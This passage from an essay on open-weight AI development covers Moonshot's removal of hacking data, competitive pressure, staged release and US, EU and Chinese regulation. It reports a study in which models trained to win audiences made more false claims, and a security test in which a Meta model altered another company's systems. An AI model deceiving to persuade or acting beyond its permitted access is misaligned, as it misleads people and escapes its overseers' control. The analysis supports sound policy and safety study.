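Moonshot is the clearest case of an open developer choosing a weaker result for safety. Constantin (2026) reports in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* that the company removed cyberattack material from the model's training, so K3.1 Pro scored 81 instead of 90.5 per cent on a hacking test.

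Moonshot had a recent reason to curb its new model's hacking ability. British and American government institutes had tested Kimi K3 and found that it helped with exploits (programs that turn a software flaw into an attack) and with other offensive operations. The Decoder reports that the model's safeguards didn't block either. Kimi K3 was well behind the leading American models, scoring 32 per cent on a set of 41 flaws in Google's Chrome browser against their average of 76.2 per cent, but a much stronger successor with equally weak safeguards would have been more dangerous. Baptista (2026), in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow*, also places the decision amid growing fear of AI-driven hacking.

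Removing the material makes sense for an open model because users can strip out its safeguards. Someone could still teach K3.1 Pro the missing skills, but that takes more expertise than disabling its refusals.

Moonshot's sacrifice was real but limited. The earlier Kimi K3 had scored 33 per cent on the same hacking test, so the company gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had. Most customers want a model that can write software, and few choose one for its hacking ability. Moonshot could therefore be careful without losing much business, and K3.1 Pro still leads the open-weight models. In terms of the payoff table at the start, Moonshot lost much less by being careful than the prisoner's dilemma assumes. The case would be stronger if the company had given up coding ability or delayed the release for several months.

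Moonshot's restraint also doesn't bind other developers. Criminals can download GLM-5.3, which Epoch's researchers used to turn security fixes into working attacks. The public gets the full benefit of Moonshot's restraint only if every developer of a comparable open model shows the same restraint.

### Models that learn to please an audience

Companies that use AI also compete, and this competition can change how a model behaves, whoever owns it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, whose title refers to Alexander's essay, El and Zou (2025) trained two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience. The models wrote sales pitches for electronic products, campaign statements for politicians, or social media posts about news articles.

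A model wrote two versions of a message about each product, politician or article. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini simulated twenty people, who each said what they thought of both versions and chose one. The model then trained on the version that the majority preferred. In one variant, it also learned to predict what the simulated people had said.

El and Zou then compared each trained model with its untrained version on new material, and used GPT-4o to check the messages for false or misleading claims. The table gives the results for the variant that included the audience's comments.

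| Task | Model | Share of contests won against the untrained version | Messages with false or misleading claims, before and after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% → 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% → 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% → 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% → 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% → 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% → 5.5% |

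Training made false claims more common in five of the six cases, although El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful. One sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material. A post about a bombing gave the death toll as 80 instead of 78. Training also made campaign statements more populist and social media posts more likely to encourage unsafe behaviour.

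The paper's abstract makes the effect sound larger than it is. It reports 188.6 per cent more disinformation on social media, which means about three more false posts in every hundred. It also pairs a 6.3 per cent gain in sales with a 14 per cent rise in deception, but these figures come from two different training methods. The rise in misleading sales pitches from Llama is smaller than the variation between repeated checks of the pitches it wrote before training.

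El and Zou repeated the experiment with an audience defined by age, income and similar traits instead of biographies. Populism and misleading sales claims rose again, but on average election disinformation didn't change and unsafe encouragement fell slightly. The gain in persuasion is better supported. When real people compared product descriptions, they preferred the trained Llama model's in 520 of 925 cases, or 56 per cent. El and Zou didn't test whether people would turn away from a seller after discovering its false claims, a risk that restrains many real businesses.

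The experiment doesn't show whether open release slows the race among developers. Each model's messages competed only with each other, so the number of developers and the ownership of the weights had no effect. The pressure came from the audience's choices. Publishing the weights wouldn't change what audiences like, and a seller could put the same pressure on a closed model if its owner allowed the training.

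Ownership affects who can intervene. El and Zou also tried to train GPT-4o-mini through OpenAI's service, but OpenAI rejected their election material, though it has no similar rule for sales or social media. No company can stop a political campaign that has downloaded Qwen from training it on such material. Open models therefore leave this form of the trap in place and remove one possible check on it.

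### Developers with nothing to sell

Some open developers are under much less commercial pressure. Ai2, the non-profit institute founded by Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen, makes the OLMo models. EleutherAI, a non-profit that grew out of an online group of volunteers, made Pythia, a set of models of different sizes for studying how size affects behaviour. Like the Swiss public consortium described earlier, both publish their weights and also their data and training code, which Moonshot and Zhipu do not release.

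They also appear to work at a calmer pace. According to Lambert's timeline, Ai2 took nine months to get from OLMo to OLMo 2 and another twelve to reach Olmo 3. Zhipu took about four months to get from GLM-5 to GLM-5.2 and two more to reach GLM-5.3. Some of Zhipu's releases were smaller updates, and Ai2 may be slower because it has less computing power, so the gap is only weak evidence that Ai2 faces less competitive pressure.

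Funding explains some open developers' freedom from competitive pressure better than openness does. Moonshot, Zhipu and DeepSeek publish weights too, but they need customers or investors and compete hard for them. In Qiu and colleagues' model, a developer opens its model completely when it would get no share of the revenue from a closed one. An institute funded by donations or public money is in much the same position, because it loses no sales by publishing its data and methods. OpenAI fits this explanation, since it began as an open non-profit and closed its strongest models after it took on investors.

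Grants don't remove every kind of rivalry. Lambert, who helped build OLMo, mainly gives scientific reasons for making open models, but he also worries that the United States is losing its hold on AI research. Donors and governments may share that worry. A public laboratory with enough money to build frontier models could face pressure to beat another country's laboratory, even if it published all its work and had no products to sell.

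## Can open development be combined with rules that bind every developer?

Developers who publish their weights still compete for users, investors and national prestige, so many people who value openness also want common rules. They disagree about whether the rules should limit what developers publish or what they train. An authority can enforce a limit on training by inspecting data centres, but it can't recall weights once thousands of people have copied them.

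### Sharing safety work and holding back capabilities

Bostrom thinks developers should share ways of controlling AI, as long as they don't give away much else. He suspects that outsiders would help more with safety than with capability. A developer soon learns when its model is less capable than it hoped, because the model fails at tasks, but it can go on wrongly believing that the model is safe. Outsiders may be harder to convince that it is safe. They also profit less from the model, so they have less reason to work on making it more powerful. If a developer is unusually conscientious, though, outsiders could help more with capability than with safety, because they might care less about safety than its own staff do.

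Developers could also share their goals and plans, which might make rivals less desperate to win. Bostrom suggests that they go further by owning shares in one another or running joint research ventures. If two companies agree that the winner will pay the loser a fifth of a prize worth 100, winning is worth 80 and losing 20, so enmity in the 2013 race model falls from 1 to 0.75. In the model's simplest version, with two teams and µ = 1, the risk of disaster then falls from 50 to 33 per cent. But such a deal ties together companies that supporters of openness want to keep independent, and competition authorities might object.

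Bostrom is less sure about openness about capabilities. It gives the public time to prepare, but it may make the race worse. Such openness would help a government see when to take over a leading laboratory, but publishing code would leave the government less to take over.

All of this is voluntary, and outsiders would struggle to notice a breach. They can read what a company publishes about safety but can't see what it has left out unless it lets inspectors in, as Anthropic did with METR. The scheme also fails if one capable developer publishes what the others withhold. For example, Moonshot's restraint over hacking skills achieved less because Zhipu released GLM-5.3.

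### Earning the right to publish weights

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025), in *Beyond the Binary*, propose that developers earn openness by showing that a release is safe enough. Their plan works roughly as follows:

1. Government AI safety institutes and specialists in fields such as biology set danger thresholds and design tests.
2. A developer tests its model and publishes the weights if the model stays below the thresholds.
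3. If the model exceeds a threshold but would be valuable to science, the developer gives the weights only to researchers whose credentials it has checked, much as UK Biobank shares health data. Alternatively, researchers use the model in a "sandbox", a closed environment that never hands over the weights.
4. If neither is safe enough, the weights stay private.

They accept that the last step might leave most of the world without access to some models.

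A shared threshold would mainly help developers who want to test their models but fear that others will publish first. OpenAI delayed gpt-oss in 2025 to run extra tests. Özcan and colleagues note that within weeks of the gpt-oss release, DeepSeek and Alibaba published models of similar capability without presenting comparable evaluations. A common rule would have required all three companies to test.

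The effect on closed leaders is harder to predict, because staged release makes rivals wait longer to catch up. In the earlier example of a perpetual race, the leader skipped its tests when rivals needed four or six months to match it, but not when they needed two or twelve. Lengthening the wait from two months to six would therefore make that leader less careful, while lengthening it from six to twelve would make it more careful.

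Restricted access also depends on every recipient keeping the weights safe. If each of 100 recipients has a 0.1 per cent chance of leaking them in a year, the chance of at least one leak is about 10 per cent. With 1,000 recipients it is 63 per cent. UK Biobank can cut off a researcher who breaks its rules, but a developer whose weights leak once has in effect published its model. Licences offer little protection. Meta's prohibited military use, but Chinese researchers allegedly used one of its models for that purpose. A sandbox avoids such leaks, but its owner can shut researchers out, so it does little to spread power.

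Developers could also make the weights harder to misuse. Özcan and colleagues describe training that resists tampering, encryption that lets only approved users modify a model, and "unlearning", which tries to erase dangerous knowledge. These methods are at an early stage. According to the House Homeland Security Committee, users can strip the safeguards from Zhipu's model with a few thousand dollars' worth of computing. Tests for open release therefore have to measure what a model can do after users modify it.

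### Would a public laboratory replace a competitor or add one?

Konwinski describes the research commons he wants as a "heavyweight contender in the open". Governments, philanthropists and companies would pay for it, and leading researchers could work at the frontier without joining a closed laboratory. In an essay from about 2024, the AI Now Institute, which studies the power of technology companies, calls for public computing power, open datasets and more university research. Governments would attach conditions to the money, such as open licences and public oversight. The institute also wants stricter competition enforcement, because it doubts that openness alone can undo the power of large companies.

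Neither plan would replace OpenAI or Anthropic. Konwinski concedes that a commons could not match the budgets of the largest private laboratories, but hopes that having less money would push its researchers towards designs and safety methods that companies overlook. The commons would therefore be an additional developer, though unlike a company it would not lose sales if it fell behind a competitor.

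An open-source commons' effect on competing laboratories depends on what it publishes. In Gan's model, three laboratories race harder when a fourth joins them. A commons wouldn't compete for the commercial prize itself, but the training methods it published could help a fourth company reach the frontier and so intensify the race. Publishing safety tests would be much less likely to have this effect.

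The policy analyst Dean Ball objects to open models because he thinks they discourage investment in new frontier models, which is close to the reason others hope they will slow the race. Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) quotes him calling open weights "inherently decelerationist". He expects them to end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI as public infrastructure. The AI Now Institute is asking for such public provision. Truth on the Market replies that Ball misunderstands how markets create value, and favours a mix of open and closed models. Investment has kept growing while open models have spread, so there is little sign so far of a slowdown.

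Funders can enforce their conditions fairly easily, since they can inspect the laboratory and withhold the next grant. But the conditions bind only the laboratories that accept the money, and a government may have other aims for it. If the government wants a national champion to beat China, the commons becomes another competitor in the race.

### Enforcing a standard or a pause

Tegmark wants every developer to meet a safety standard before continuing, which would change all their incentives at once. In the payoff table at the start, a company gains one point by rushing whatever its rival does, so an expected penalty of more than one point makes it better to be careful. If the authority catches only one breach in five, the penalty must exceed five points. A company that is close to bankruptcy, or that expects to win everything, may rush despite such a penalty.

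Public weights weaken a pause because anyone can keep training them. A ban on large new training runs could still allow improvements like the one from Kimi K3 to K3.1 Pro, which came mainly from later training. Regulators also could not station inspectors in every group that retrains a downloaded model.

Authorities could act at several points, and each would miss something.

| Where an authority could act | What it could stop | What it would miss |
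|---|---|---|
| Chip makers and large data centres | Training of new frontier models | Small training runs, and data centres in countries outside the agreement |
| Cloud companies | Use of very large models on rented computers | Models that run on a customer's own machines |
| Model-sharing sites such as Hugging Face | Easy downloads of a banned model | Private copies and foreign sites |
| Businesses that use AI | Open commercial use of a banned model | A renamed version inside another product |

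Rules that bind every developer would most likely be enforced through chips and data centres. Chips cannot be copied the way weights and methods can, few companies make advanced ones, and the largest data centres are visible in satellite images. A limit on large training runs would also be the easiest rule to combine with openness, because developers could still publish whatever they built below it.

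Rules that bind every developer are hard to enforce because capable models no longer need the largest data centres. Epoch AI estimates that Moonshot trained Kimi K2.5 with 5.8 × 10²⁴ operations. If an Nvidia H100 chip sustains 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, about 1,700 of them could do this in 100 days. SpaceX's site in Tennessee has the equivalent of 1,475,000 H100s, so inspectors would have to notice a cluster roughly a thousandth of that size. A run of 10²⁶ operations would take about 29,000 chips over the same period and be much easier to find. Kimi K2.5 would fall below even the limit of 10²⁵ that Anthropic recommends. Regulators would have to keep lowering the limit as methods improved, and they would have to do so sooner if developers published their methods.

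MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, would also use the cloud companies and model-sharing sites. It would become illegal to distribute any model, open or closed, that failed its safety assessment. Some object that users can remove an open model's safeguards anyway. He replies that people can do the same to closed models through fine-tuning or distillation. The comparison is imperfect, because the owner of a closed model can watch for such attempts and close accounts. But he is right that a ban can be useful even if some people get around it.

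A ban on the best open models would be easier to enforce because they are so large. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, which take up 1.4 terabytes even at half a byte each. Holding them in memory takes 18 H100 chips, which most users would have to rent. Meta's Muse Glimmer runs on a personal computer, so a ban on it couldn't be enforced this way. But a ban could affect the race without stopping criminals, because companies that answer to investors would mostly obey it. A banned model would therefore do much less to help new competitors catch up.

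American law can't easily reach foreign hosts. MacCarthy therefore wants to cooperate with China on narrow dangers such as cyberattacks, and to allow only models that meet American safety rules into the American market. The market restriction gives the United States less leverage over open developers than over closed ones, since customers such as Airbnb and DoorDash pay the Chinese developers nothing. Excluded developers would still lose influence and some paying customers.

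### What Washington decided

American officials spent the summer of 2026 arguing about open-weight models, mostly because of China. In June the Commerce Department had given Anthropic an order of a kind that works only on closed models. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreigner access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5. Anthropic couldn't check every user's nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

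In July the administration was reportedly reviving a plan to ban Chinese models. Other ideas included making companies liable for hosting them, and Lawfare, a publication on national security law, quotes Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent saying that sanctions were "on the table". Chow (2026) reports in *Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* that critics expected restrictions to hurt American innovation. The technology companies' open letter appeared four days after the reports of the planned ban, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open-weights letter*, and by 3 August more than 270 organisations had signed it, by Microsoft's count.

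The signatories got most of what they wanted. On 4 August the White House showed companies its framework for checking the cybersecurity risks of new models before release. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) cited three people familiar with the framework who said it would not apply to open-weight models. China's state news agency, Xinhua, reported that the government might still review an open model later if the model's capabilities jumped. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) noted that the framework was still unpublished and its coverage unclear.

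Under an exemption like this, a company has a reason to publish weights even if it has no interest in spreading power. MacCarthy gives the example of Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, a closed model that altered another company's internal systems during a security test. Meta planned to publish the weights of the model's successor, which would exempt it from review. The exemption is easier to defend for models well behind the frontier, but the best open models are now only about three months behind.

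The US government had not imposed the threatened ban by mid-October. *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* (CTB with Zhou Zhou, 2026) reported that the government had not responded to the copying allegations by adding Chinese open-weight companies to the Entity List, which restricts American exports to listed firms, although Zhipu was already on it. The newsletter said a narrower response was taking shape, with limits on government purchases, support for American open models, and technical defences by companies such as Anthropic. The Star's *Congress advances new bill to give US edge in open-source AI race* (2026) describes a bill to promote American open models and publicise the risks of Chinese ones. Official support was uneven, however. *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* (Stan, 2026) pointed out that a White House list of 15 critical technologies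 in August omitted open-weight AI.

The two House chairmen made 12 recommendations on 20 November. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several of them:

- an American open-weight AI initiative
- a standard for recording where models come from
- an "AI bill of materials"
- systematic evaluation of Chinese models
- a bar on Chinese models in federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure

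These five measures would mostly change what buyers do. A contractor would have to know which models it used, and an inspector could compare the contractor's list with its software, although the inspector might miss a renamed copy. None of the measures would make an American developer slow down, and the initiative would give the United States another developer to compete with China's.

A day earlier, a rule on remote access to chips had taken effect. It requires licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a November 2026 note by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Moonshot, which develops open models, gave up a planned data centre in Indonesia, which shows that governments can use hardware to restrain such a developer. But the rule restrains only one side, so it may widen the American lead without making anyone more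 careful. The United States could use the licences to support a fairer bargain, like the one Stafford and Trager modelled, by granting them to Chinese laboratories that accepted inspections. It could later withdraw a licence, which it can't do with published weights.

### Rules in Europe and China

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, already sets binding rules for open models. It excuses developers who publish a model under a free and open licence from some paperwork, such as technical documentation for regulators, but they must still respect copyright and publish a summary of their training data. The exemption ends if a model poses "systemic risk", which the Act presumes once training has taken more than 10²⁵ operations. The developer must then assess and reduce the risks and report serious incidents, even if anyone can download the weights. Under the Act's original timetable,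 the European Commission could begin fining developers in August 2026.

Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 also falls below that line, though the Commission can still designate models below it. A voluntary code helps developers comply. *Beyond the Binary* says the code advises both open and closed developers to adopt core safety measures before release, especially for open models, because nobody can monitor them afterwards.

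China's 2023 rules on generative AI also cover both kinds of model, but Özcan and colleagues found that they deal more with content, intellectual property and users' rights than with dangerous capabilities. That may change, as the Chinese news site ifeng reported in November 2026 that China's economic planning agency would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards for the whole life cycle of AI systems. Since Chinese companies make most of the leading open-weight models, a strict Chinese standard could affect open development more than any American one. It isn't clear from the announcement whether the standards will limit what companies publish.

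### Would the rules shut out open developers?

Rules written for OpenAI and Google could leave only companies of that size in business. If a safety audit cost $2 million, it would equal 0.02 per cent of the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on computing in one quarter, but a fifth of a small laboratory's $10 million annual budget.

Some rules would shut out open developers whatever their size. An essay in Just Security, an online law journal, points out that export controls on open models would force developers to check who their users are, which it says would destroy "the core of open access". Another Just Security essay argues that ending US open-weight development would drive users to Chinese models, because most universities, start-ups and governments will never be able to build their own. American AI would then be more concentrated, while open development would continue elsewhere.

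Supporters of regulation can answer part of this by easing the duties of small developers and having public institutes do the testing for free. The European Union's Act doesn't exempt small firms, but it does ease some burdens, such as paperwork. The Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models* (2026) proposes a safe harbour (usually legal protection for those who meet set conditions) for open weights. In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (2026), Hedlin calls on the government to make safer open models a national priority. That would give careful users a better choice, but people who want a dangerous model could still use one.

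A broader objection is that the United States would fall behind China if it regulated, because China won't. A July essay in Lawfare calls this a fallacy. China's plans for its own standards give that view some support, though they would give it more if the two countries agreed on what to test.

Exemptions based on computing power remain awkward. A limit low enough to cover Kimi K2.5 would also cover many laboratories with a couple of thousand chips, while a higher one would exempt Kimi K2.5, which came within two points of GPT-5. Regulators could avoid this by basing the heavier duties on dangerous capabilities, however cheaply a developer had trained the model. The developer would learn which duties applied only after paying for the training, but before publishing the weights, when someone could still stop the release.
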